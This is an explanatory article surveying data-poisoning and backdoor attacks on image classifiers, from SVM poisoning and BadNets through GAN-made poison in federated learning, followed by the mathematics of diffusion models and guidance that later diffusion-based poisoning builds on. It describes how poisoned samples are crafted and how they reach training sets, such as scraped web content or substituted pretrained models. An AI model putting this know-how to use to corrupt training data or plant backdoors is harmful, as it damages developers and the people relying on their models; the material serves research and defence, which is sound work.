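# Generating Poisoned Training Samples with Denoising Diffusion Models

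## Data poisoning and the first generative methods, up to 2023

A denoising diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data, usually images, by removing the noise a little at a time. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or adds training data so that a model trained on it performs worse or behaves as the attacker wishes. Since 2023, researchers have used diffusion models to make poisoned samples that pass for ordinary data. The aims, the vocabulary and much of the mathematics come from a decade of earlier work. The immediate motive also comes from that work, because the generators that researchers tried first left traces in the samples they produced.

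In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a classifier to tell a handwritten 7 from a handwritten 1 using just 100 labelled images. They used a support vector machine that places a flat boundary between the two classes, with as wide a margin as the data allow. They then added one 7 labelled as a 1, and changed its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's mistakes. This straightened the 7's lower stroke, so that it looked partly like a 1. In example runs on this and two other pairs of digits, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. With so few training images, the results varied a lot from run to run, and they don't imply that one poisoned image in a million would have the same effect.

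### What the attacker wants, and what the labels show

Biggio and colleagues wanted the classifier to make more mistakes of any kind, so their attack is untargeted poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a specific mistake, such as making the trained model read the 7 on one particular cheque as a 1, without changing the model's other answers.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a small "x" in the corner of a digit image as a trigger. Their model read digits accurately unless the mark was present, in which case it gave the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen. They also used a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign as a trigger for a road-sign model, whose accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point. Testing such a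 model on ordinary images will not reveal the backdoor, so researchers separately report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to run the whole training procedure. In most later work, the attacker controls only a limited number or share of the training samples, called the poison budget. In the example of the 7s and 1s, the budget was one image alongside 100 clean ones.

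A 7 labelled "1" is a mislabelled sample, and a person who looks at it will see the problem. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that finding such samples takes little effort. They hid 100 mislabelled images containing a backdoor trigger among 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images. A clean-label sample avoids this problem because its label matches what a person sees in the image.

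Correct labels remove most of the attack's force. If a triggered image labelled "7" plainly shows a 7, the classifier can learn the label from the digit's shape, so training does little to link the trigger to the label. Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With correct labels and the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then made the poisoned images harder to recognise by their normal features, while keeping them clear enough that a person would still agree with the label. Nearly every clean-label backdoor needs a similar compromise. *PoiCGAN* (2026) still cites this weakness as motivation, arguing that clean-label attacks often fail because their features are not distinct enough, while label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to real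 samples, makes the resulting model behave conspicuously.

Targeted attacks work better with clean labels because they need to change only one prediction. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) needed a single poisoned image when the victim retrained only the last part of an existing network, and about 50 when the victim retrained all of it.

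### Two nested optimisations

The attacker chooses the data, the victim trains on it, and only the model that comes out counts. Write C for the clean data, P for the poisoned samples and θ for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The victim's training finds

θ(P) = the θ that minimises L_train(C ∪ P, θ),

where L_train measures how badly the model fits its training labels. The attacker's task wraps around this one:

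choose P, within the budget, to minimise L_adv(θ(P)).

Here L_adv measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For the 7 on the cheque, it is the model's loss on that image with 1 as the label. For a backdoor, it is the average loss on triggered images with the attacker's class as the label. For untargeted poisoning, it is the negative of the ordinary loss on test images, so minimising it makes the model worse.

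To improve a poisoned image, the attacker has to know how a small change in its pixels would change θ(P), the result of the whole training run. This is easier to work out for a support vector machine, because its solution satisfies a known set of equations. Biggio and colleagues differentiated those equations to calculate how the boundary would shift. Even then, the error has many local peaks, and climbing step by step finds a good one but not necessarily the highest.

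The shortcut is not available for deep networks. An attacker could in principle differentiate through every step of training, but *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this would involve about 100,000 steps in its setting, with numerical error growing along the way. The attacker also does not know the victim's random initial weights or the order in which the victim will feed in the data, so even poison fitted perfectly to one training run may have no effect in another.

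Every practical poisoning attack on a deep network only approximates the optimal poison. Huang and colleagues looked only two training steps ahead and averaged the result over 24 surrogate models, which the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. The surrogates were at different stages of training, so the poison had to work at any of them. Shafahi and colleagues had used a cruder method, changing an image until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the target. This works only if retraining leaves those representations mostly unchanged. A low success rate in an experiment is weak evidence that a model is safe, because all these methods fall short of the optimum and a better approximation may be found later, as has usually happened.

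Both approaches craft samples one batch at a time, starting from existing images. An attacker who wants thousands of samples might prefer to train a generator once and then draw as many as needed.

### Poison from generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the usual tool for making realistic images until diffusion models displaced them. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real. Each round of training improves the discriminator's estimates, then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator rates its samples as real more often.

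Turner and colleagues used a GAN to make their hard-to-recognise images. They found the generator inputs that came closest to reproducing two pictures, one from the target class and one from another class, and generated a new picture from a point about a fifth of the way between them. The backdoors worked, though less well than those built from tiny pixel changes computed to confuse a classifier. The researchers suspected that blur was the reason. A blurry picture has no strong features, so the classifier can get it right by learning only a weak link between trigger and class, which is not enough to override the features of a sharp photograph when the trigger later appears on one. A follow-up test fits this explanation, since a little random noise in the poisoned images strengthened the attack and a lot of noise ruined it. A generator for poison therefore has to make good images even if no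 human will inspect them.

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built the attacker's aim into the training itself. Their system, pGAN, adds a third network, a classifier C that stands in for the victim, to the generator G and the discriminator D:

min over G, max over D and C, of α·V(D, G) + (1 − α)·W(C, G).

V is the usual GAN term and measures how well D separates real samples from generated ones. W is the classifier's training loss, with the sign reversed, on a mixture of real and poisoned data. The number α sets the balance between V and W. At α = 1, the formula describes an ordinary GAN and the samples are harmless imitations. As α falls, the samples become less realistic but more damaging, and at α = 0 nothing keeps them close to real data.

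When pGAN's samples made up 40% of the training data for a classifier that separates 3s from 5s, they raised its error from 2.5% to over 12%. That is a modest effect for so much poisoned data, and the attack was far more efficient when it targeted a specific error. In a classifier for all ten digits, poisoning 4% of the data raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The samples were labeled "5" and mixed features of both digits, so only some of them were clean-label.

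A filter that removes outliers, meaning samples far from their neighbours, discarded a smaller share of pGAN's digits than of the genuine ones, which seems to favour the attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator kept to typical shapes and neglected the rarer ways of writing a digit, so its digits varied less than real handwriting.

### Federated learning

The next GAN attacks moved to a setting in which nobody can look at the training data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning as a way to train on private material such as the photos and typed messages on people's phones. In each round the server sends the current model to a selection of devices, the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages what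 comes back:

new global weights = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k,

where w_k is the set of weights from client k, n_k is the number of samples that client holds, and n is the total. Some later studies use a plain average and give every selected client the same say. If ten clients take part in a round, one malicious client then supplies a tenth of the new model.

The server cannot inspect the training data because the system is designed to keep it on the clients' devices. It can examine the weights that clients send and reject any client whose weights look unusual. But honest clients can send unusual weights too, because, as McMahan and colleagues stress, the data on one person's phone is not representative of everyone's. A defence that rejects every unusual client therefore also discards much of what the system is meant to learn.

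An attacker who controls one client in federated learning may have no samples of the class under attack. For example, a client that holds only 1s has no 7s to mislabel. *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (2019) used a GAN to generate the missing samples. The attacker first takes part as a normal client while secretly training the GAN to imitate other participants' data. The attacker then trains on the imitations with labels of their choice and uploads an enlarged version of the resulting update. The global model reached more than 80% accuracy on both its intended task and the attacker's task.

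*PoisonGAN* (2021) developed the idea. Each new global model carries traces of all the clients' data, and the method uses successive models to regenerate samples of the target classes. The attacker then uses these samples in two familiar attacks, label flipping and backdoors. The GAN provides more samples but does nothing to disguise the attack. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), who propose a diffusion-based rival in *PCDM*, object that models trained on PoisonGAN's data usually differ a good deal from those trained by honest clients. Their criticism favors their own method, but wrong labels tend to cause such differences wherever the images come from.

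*VagueGAN* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, September 2023) uses a GAN to generate the poison itself, in an untargeted attack. The generator deliberately produces vague samples, which look legitimate but are noisy and poor in detail. In the digit example, the malicious client would train on smudged 7s and 1s, and its update would pull the shared model towards a blurred representation of both digits. The attacker can adjust how vague the samples are. Vaguer samples do more harm and also push the client's model further from those of honest clients.

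### Why sameness gave VagueGAN away

GANs have a well-known failure called mode collapse. A mode is a region where data are common, such as the 7s with a bar through the stem. The discriminator judges whether a sample looks real, and basic GAN training doesn't reward the generator for covering every mode. If the discriminator accepts one kind of 7 as real, training can push more and more of the random inputs towards that 7, until the generator produces little else. Muñoz-González and colleagues named mode collapse as a risk for pGAN and used standard remedies against it.

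*A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024) presents the VagueGAN attack along with a defence, Model Consistency-Based Defense, that exploits a milder relative of this problem, the consistency of GAN outputs. The server never sees a sample, but it can monitor the distribution of the weights that each client sends over successive rounds. A client that keeps training on near-copies tends to send weights that are more alike than those produced by varied data, so the server can detect it even when no single update is extreme. Full mode collapse is only a guess at the cause, because a generator can avoid collapse and still produce less variety than real people do.

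Sun and colleagues cite this weakness as their reason for turning to diffusion models in 2026, since the random steps in the generation process should make the samples more varied. Their experiments compare VagueGAN with the diffusion method. Researchers in the field still use GANs, as in *PoiCGAN*.

### Routes into a training set

The easiest way to get poisoned samples into a training set is through the open web. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can post images on social media or edit a collaborative site such as Wikipedia, then wait for an automated collector to pick up the content. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) start from this threat in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, because developers often train large models on scraped data that hardly anyone has looked at. An attacker can also submit samples to shared collections.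 Biggio and colleagues gave the example of malware repositories, which routinely gather samples from outsiders and pass them on as training data for security software. A dishonest employee can add samples directly. In federated learning, the attacker only needs to take over or impersonate a participating device.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the victim's dataset, because many developers download a trained model and adapt it. Gu and colleagues found that the usual ways of obtaining such models often allowed someone to substitute a backdoored copy. Their backdoor for American road signs partly survived retraining on Swedish ones, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

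These openings are documented, but they are not evidence that attacks have taken place. The closest thing to a field test in this early work is an experiment by Huang and colleagues on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for customers without showing them how. The researchers submitted their own poisoned data, and the poison worked. That makes the threat more credible, but the only model they damaged was their own. The evidence for diffusion-made poison from Souri and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues is also experimental, since they attacked models that they had trained themselves on research datasets.

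## How diffusion models add noise, learn to remove it and take conditions, 2015 to 2023

Training a diffusion model involves no discriminator, so it avoids the pressure that leads GANs to mode collapse. The network learns the simpler task of removing a known amount of noise that the training procedure has added to an image. Training uses every image in the collection, including rare ones such as 7s with a bar through the stem, and denoising those badly would increase the network's training loss. This is a good reason to expect more variety from a diffusion model than from a GAN, although some methods of steering a diffusion model remove most of that advantage.

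In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) adapted the idea from the physics of processes such as ink spreading through water. A fixed forward process gradually destroys the structure in the data, and a learned reverse process restores it. They tried this on a two-dimensional spiral, handwritten digits, small photographs, and pictures of bark and dead leaves. Five years later, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) wrote that to their knowledge nobody had shown such models generating high-quality samples. Their own version, usually called DDPM after the paper's initials, produced such samples, and most later work builds on it.

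### Adding noise

A pixel value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, and Ho and colleagues rescale it to run from −1 to 1. Write x_0 for the rescaled image. Step t of the forward process shrinks the current image slightly and adds noise to every pixel:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε_t.

Here ε_t is a fresh set of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the noise added at step t is β_t, and the list of β values is the noise schedule. The shrinking keeps the added noise from making the pixel values grow. If their variance starts at 1, it stays at 1, because (1 − β_t) + β_t = 1.

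Training needs images at every noise level, and producing x_500 by adding noise 500 times would be slow. There is a shortcut, because independent Gaussian draws add up to another Gaussian draw whose variance is the sum of theirs. Putting x_1 into the formula for x_2 gives

x_2 = √((1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)) · x_0 + √((1 − β_2)β_1) · ε_1 + √β_2 · ε_2.

The two noise terms together have variance (1 − β_2)β_1 + β_2, which equals 1 − (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2). A single draw ε with that variance can therefore replace them. Define the signal fraction ᾱ_t as the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. If the pattern holds at step t − 1, the noise variance at step t is (1 − β_t)(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) + β_t = 1 − ᾱ_t, so it holds at step t as well. Hence, for every t,

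x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

One multiplication and one draw of noise now take an image to any step.

### What survives the noise

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Multiplying 1 − β across the steps shows how fast an image disappears. The last column tracks a faint change to one pixel, equal to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, or 0.125 on the scale from −1 to 1.

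| Step t | Signal fraction ᾱ_t | Image scaled by √ᾱ_t | Size of the noise √(1 − ᾱ_t) | What is left of a 0.125 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 250 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

At step 100 the change has hardly shrunk, but the noise on the same pixel is nearly three times as large. By step 1,000 the image is effectively pure noise, so generation can begin from random numbers.

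Broad shapes last longer because they involve many pixels that change together. Suppose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is brighter by 0.125. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so at step 100, averaging over the 100 pixels cuts it from 0.32 to 0.032, while the brightening is still 0.12 and stands out. A pattern that brightens one pixel and darkens the next averages out to zero. The stroke of a 7 and the yellow note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign are both broad shapes.

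Ho and colleagues demonstrated the effect by fixing one noisy image and having the model denoise it several times. The results differed only in fine detail when the image was lightly noised, but shared only large-scale features when it was heavily noised. Large features also appear first during generation, and details last.

The noise alone does not erase a faint pattern at step 100. A detector that knew the exact pattern could combine the evidence from all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, and the pattern would then stand out at about 20 times the noise. By step 500, it would stand out at only about twice the noise. At moderate noise levels, the denoising network does more than the noise to remove the pattern. It fills in whatever is typical of its training images, so it removes an unfamiliar checkerboard of tiny changes along with the noise. A network trained on images containing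 the checkerboard might well put it back.

### Learning to remove it

The reverse process removes noise one step at a time, which is manageable when the steps are small. Given x_t, the probability of a candidate x_{t−1} depends on how common such images are at that noise level and on how likely the forward process was to turn it into x_t. When β_t is small, only candidates in a narrow range could plausibly have produced x_t. Over that range the logarithm of the image density is close to a straight line, so multiplying the forward process's Gaussian by this density shifts its centre but barely changes its shape. The reverse step is therefore also close to Gaussian, and the network mainly has to find its centre. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took this result about the Gaussian form from earlier mathematics.

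Ho and colleagues let the network find the centre indirectly, by predicting the noise. Training repeats a short cycle: pick an image, a step t and a draw of noise ε at random, mix them with the closed formula, and ask the network for the noise. The loss is the average squared error,

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t)‖²,

where E is the average over the random choices, ε_θ is the network's prediction, and θ now stands for the weights of the denoising network instead of the victim's. One network serves all the steps and receives t as an input.

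The theory behind the model gives a weighted version of this loss, with extra weight on nearly clean images. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights so that training could focus more on noisier images, which are harder to denoise. This improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17. FID, the usual measure of image quality, compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better.

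A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image. Solving the closed formula for x_0 gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

Minimising a squared error leads to an average, so x̂_0 is roughly the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t. For a heavily noised digit that may be a blur of a 7 and a 1. The formula also magnifies mistakes. An error in the predicted noise turns into an error about a third as large in x̂_0 at step 100, but 3.4 times as large at step 500 and nearly 160 times at step 1,000. For this reason the model does not jump straight to x̂_0. It takes a small step and estimates again:

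x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z.

Here z is fresh noise, scaled by σ_t and left out at the last step. Ho and colleagues got similar results with σ_t² equal to β_t and with a slightly smaller value. For the smaller value, *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes an equivalent step in which the model first predicts x_0, then draws x_{t−1} from its distribution given x_t and that prediction.

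A thousand steps mean a thousand runs of the network. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the cost at about 20 hours for 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, on a graphics card that needed less than a minute for the same job with a GAN. They noticed that the training loss involves only the closed formula for x_t and never uses the path from one step to the next. A model trained for DDPM can therefore follow other paths without any retraining. Their method, DDIM, goes from step t to any earlier step s by

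x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε_θ(x_t, t).

The update adds the predicted noise back to the estimated clean image, in the smaller amount that belongs to step s. On the standard schedule, a jump from step 500 to step 250 multiplies the estimate by 0.72 and the predicted noise by 0.69, then adds the two. Skipping steps in this way made generation 10 to 50 times faster at similar quality.

DDIM adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Song and colleagues found that the same starting noise led to images with similar large features regardless of the number of steps. Different starting noise produces different images, so the variety that Sun and colleagues expected from random steps does not depend on them.

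### Giving the network a condition

None of this gives the user a say in what the model generates. Conditioning means supplying extra information y, such as the class "7" or a caption, that changes the output. The direct way is to feed y to the network during training, next to the image that it belongs to:

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖².

A network that is given the label "7" with a noisy image of a 7 can predict the noise more accurately, so training leads it to use the label. At generation time the user supplies the label, and each step removes whatever does not look like part of a 7. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes a class-conditional network that computes a multiplier and an offset from the class and the step number, then applies them to its internal signals in every block of layers. Captions usually enter through cross-attention,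 which gives each region of the image a weighted mix of the words, with larger weights on the words most relevant to that region.

The label has changed the network's task, and one might ask whether it has also changed the noising. Dhariwal and Nichol prove that it has not, provided the noise does not depend on the label. Let q be the ordinary forward process and q̂ the same process with a label y attached to each image. The assumption is that q̂(x_t | x_{t−1}, y) = q(x_t | x_{t−1}). To find the noising step for someone who cannot see the labels, average over them:

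q̂(x_t | x_{t−1}) = ∫ q̂(x_t | x_{t−1}, y) · q̂(y | x_{t−1}) dy

= q(x_t | x_{t−1}) · ∫ q̂(y | x_{t−1}) dy

= q(x_t | x_{t−1}).

The middle line uses the assumption and moves q outside the integral, since q no longer depends on y. The last line holds because the probabilities of all labels add up to 1. The same argument applies to every step, so the whole forward process is unchanged. The starting images are also the same, so the overall distribution of noisy images is the same at every step. By Bayes' rule, the reverse process without labels is therefore unchanged too.

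Only the reverse process for a given label is different:

q̂(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) = q(x_{t−1} | x_t) · q̂(y | x_{t−1}) / q̂(y | x_t).

The ordinary reverse step favours likely images, and the new factor q̂(y | x_{t−1}) gives extra weight to those that fit the label. The denominator does not depend on x_{t−1} and only makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The theorem requires only that the noise not depend on the condition. It holds for the label "7", but also for irrelevant conditions such as the photographer's birthday or a row of random numbers. It is therefore not evidence that a condition is useful.

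### When a condition has no effect

Whether a condition matters depends on the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. The score points in the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable, and the network has been estimating it all along. If the clean image were known to be x_0, the log density of x_t would be −‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t)) plus a constant. Its gradient is −ε / √(1 − ᾱ_t). Averaging over the clean images that could lie behind x_t turns ε into the best prediction of the noise, so

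∇ log p(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

Every gradient here is with respect to x_t, so it says how each pixel should change.

For a labelled image, Bayes' rule gives p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y). Take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and then the gradient. The term p(y) drops out because it doesn't depend on the image, leaving

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

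The term ∇ log p(x_t) pulls the sample towards realistic images of any kind, and the guiding term, ∇ log p(y | x_t), pulls it towards images that a perfect classifier would label y. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already used a general form of this guidance in 2015. They multiplied a model's distribution by a second function that favoured certain images, and used the product to remove noise from images and fill in missing parts.

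Now suppose that y has nothing to do with the images, as with random numbers attached to photographs. Then p(y | x_0) = p(y) for every clean image. The noise does not depend on y, so a noisy image reveals y only through the clean image behind it:

p(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x_0) · p(x_0 | x_t) dx_0 = p(y).

This is the same number for every x_t, so its gradient is zero and the guiding term vanishes. The conditional score therefore equals the ordinary score, and a network that learned it perfectly would generate the same range of images whatever value of y it received.

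In *No Training, No Problem*, Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024) applied the result to get an unconditional prediction from a model trained only with conditions, by feeding it a random condition. The images were almost identical to those from the standard method, which trains for the unconditional case. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this use, because it requires y and the images to be independent in the training data. A network that has learned what "dog" means will respond to "dog" even if the word was chosen at random. Sadat and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatched pairs lie outside the training data and that the prediction need not equal the true unconditional one, but report that this caused no trouble in practice.

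Real networks also learn from finite data, in which random numbers can correlate with image features by chance. A network may then respond slightly to a condition that should have no effect. This error does not make the images more harmful or more useful. A condition gets its meaning from the pairs in the training data or from an additional loss that rewards a particular response to it.

### Guidance from a classifier

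Feeding a class to the network often gives a weaker effect than the user wants. Guidance strengthens it at generation time. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier on noisy images and added its gradient, multiplied by a scale s, to every step. In terms of the predicted noise, the rule is

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t).

At s = 1, this is the decomposition from Bayes' rule, with the classifier replacing the guiding term. At larger values, the model behaves as though the classifier's probability had been raised to the power s, which favours images that the classifier assigns to the class with high confidence.

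In a test with a model that had no class input, the classifier gave the intended classes a probability of about 50% at a scale of 1, but the pictures did not look like those classes. At a scale of 10, a request for a Pembroke Welsh corgi produced recognisable corgis, and the probability rose to nearly 100%.

Guidance reduces the variety of generated images. Dhariwal and Nichol measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall, the share of real images within the range of the generated ones. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a model that also receives the class as input. BigGAN-deep was among the best GANs of the time.

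| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model's recall, the share of the real data's variety that it covers, is more than twice the GAN's. With strong guidance, the two models have about the same precision, and most of the difference in recall disappears. Any claim that diffusion makes more varied poison than a GAN therefore needs to be reported with the guidance strength.

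Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised the concern that guidance might improve scores by fooling the networks used to compute them, since attackers also follow a classifier's gradient to build images that fool it. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without producing such images, and the corgi images support this. But the result at scale 1 shows that a classifier's output can differ from a person's judgment, and the danger is greater when the criterion is something other than whether an image looks like a dog.

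### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier by turning the Bayes split around. The guiding term equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score, so a diffusion model that can estimate both already contains a classifier of sorts. They trained a single network for the two jobs by replacing the label with an empty one, ∅, at random during training. Doing so for 10% or 20% of the images worked equally well, and 50% was worse. At generation time they exaggerate the difference that the label makes:

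ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − w · ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅).

At w = 0 this is ordinary conditioning. A larger w moves the image further towards features specific to the label and away from features common to all images. With captions, the empty label is an empty string. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) writes the rule as ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)), which is the same rule with s = 1 + w. The two conventions are easy to confuse because "no guidance" is w = 0 in one and s = 1 in the other.

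Stronger guidance again improves image quality but reduces variety. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a little guidance (w = 0.1) improved the FID from 1.80 to 1.55, but a lot (w = 4) worsened it to 26.22. The Inception score, which rewards images that a recognition network can classify with confidence, rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at w = 4. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could matter most for kinds of data that are already rare.

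Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice at each step. When Ho and Salimans accounted for the extra computation in a test at 128 by 128 pixels, their best FID was about 3.0, against 2.97 with a classifier, so the new method was simpler but no better. *Generative Models* (2026), however, reports that classifier-free guidance gives much better quality than classifier guidance. Its explanation is that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a conditional diffusion model has to account for the whole image. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) builds the effect of guidance into the training loss, which removes the second run and doubles the speed of generation.

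If a condition is independent of the data, the conditional and unconditional predictions should be equal, so guidance has no effect. If a trained network's predictions still differ slightly, guidance multiplies that accidental difference by 1 + w. A visible effect at high guidance therefore does not prove that the condition carries information.

### Guidance from any loss

Classifier guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy images, and few such classifiers exist. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, made ordinary networks usable by showing them the estimated clean image instead of the noisy one. Let f be any network that analyses images, c the desired result, and ℓ a loss that measures how far f's output is from c. The rule is

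ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + s(t) · ∇ ℓ(c, f(x̂_0)),

where s(t) is the strength of guidance at step t. The estimate x̂_0 depends on x_t through the denoising network, so the gradient has to pass back through that network as well. Early estimates are blurred averages, as in the mix of a 7 and a 1, but Bansal and colleagues found them good enough to give useful directions. With f as a face-recognition network, the method steers towards a particular person. They also used object detectors and networks that divide a scene into regions, all without retraining the diffusion model.

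Sometimes this guidance kept the images realistic but did not make them match the request. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second correction. It looks for the change Δ to the estimated clean image that most reduces ℓ(c, f(x̂_0 + Δ)), then converts it into a change in the predicted noise:

ε̃ = ε̂ − √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · Δ.

This search does not involve the denoising network, so it is cheaper per step and presses harder on the criterion.

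Complicated criteria often caused the opposite failure, in which images had artefacts that no real photograph would have. Weaker guidance did not always remove them. Bansal and colleagues suspected that such criteria discard so much of the image that their gradients carry little information about realism. They therefore added one step's worth of noise back and denoised again, several times at the same noise level, so that the diffusion model could correct the artefacts.

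The diffusion model steers samples towards realistic images, and the loss steers them towards whatever goal its designer chose. The mathematics does not require that goal to be benign, and Souri and colleagues later used a poisoning loss in this way. The artefacts show that the two aims can conflict, so using a diffusion model does not guarantee realism, which needs to be checked in each case.

### Starting from a real image

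All these methods begin from pure noise and influence the steps that follow. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, changed the starting point. They take an existing picture x_g, add noise up to an intermediate step t_0, and run the reverse process from there:

x_{t_0} = √ᾱ_{t_0} · x_g + √(1 − ᾱ_{t_0}) · ε, followed by ordinary denoising from t_0 down to 0.

The input picture acts as the condition, and the model needs no labels, captions or extra training. Ho and colleagues did something similar in 2020, when they noised pairs of face photographs for 500 steps, blended them and denoised the blends into new faces. Meng and colleagues intended their method as a tool for artists. A user paints a rough landscape in a few coloured strokes, the noise hides the strokes' unnatural edges, and the denoising fills in plausible trees and water where the user painted them.

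The choice of t_0 balances realism against faithfulness to the original painting. With little noise the result still looks like a painting, while with a lot it looks like a photograph but may show a different scene. Meng and colleagues found that a t_0 between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise suited most paintings. On the standard schedule, the original's pixel values are multiplied by 0.63 at the 30% point and 0.16 at the 60% point. Meng and colleagues also proved that the result can move only a limited distance from the original, and that this limit rises with the amount of noise. In their comparisons with GAN-based tools, human judges found SDEdit's pictures more realistic up to 98% of the time.

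A photograph of a 7 that goes through this process at a low noise level should come out as a 7, with its fine detail redrawn. This is useful for making new images that still fit their labels. The redrawing can also erase a faint pattern that an attacker has hidden in a photograph, and some later defences rely on this effect.

### Latent diffusion

Diffusion on full-sized images takes a lot of computation, much of it for detail that nobody notices. Ho and colleagues calculated how much information their model needs to reproduce a CIFAR-10 image exactly, and found that more than half of it described differences too small to see, averaging about one brightness level out of 255.

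*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) saves that effort by compressing the images first. An encoder turns each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. Both are trained beforehand. The diffusion model then works on latents only:

z_0 = encoder(x_0), z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, and, after denoising to ẑ_0, x = decoder(ẑ_0).

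The noising formula, the loss and the conditioning methods still apply, with z in place of x. Bansal and colleagues apply universal guidance to Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent text-to-image model, by decoding the estimated latent into an image before passing it to f. The 2021 work also introduced cross-attention layers for captions and for boxes that mark where objects should go.

A photograph can lose detail by passing through the encoder and decoder once, even with no noise added. Suppose an encoder turns a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. It replaces 786,432 numbers with 16,384, or one for every 48. Many slightly different images must then share nearly the same latent, and the decoder returns much the same picture for all of them. The compression is designed to make losses hard to see, so they fall on exact pixel values,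 fine texture and very small lettering.

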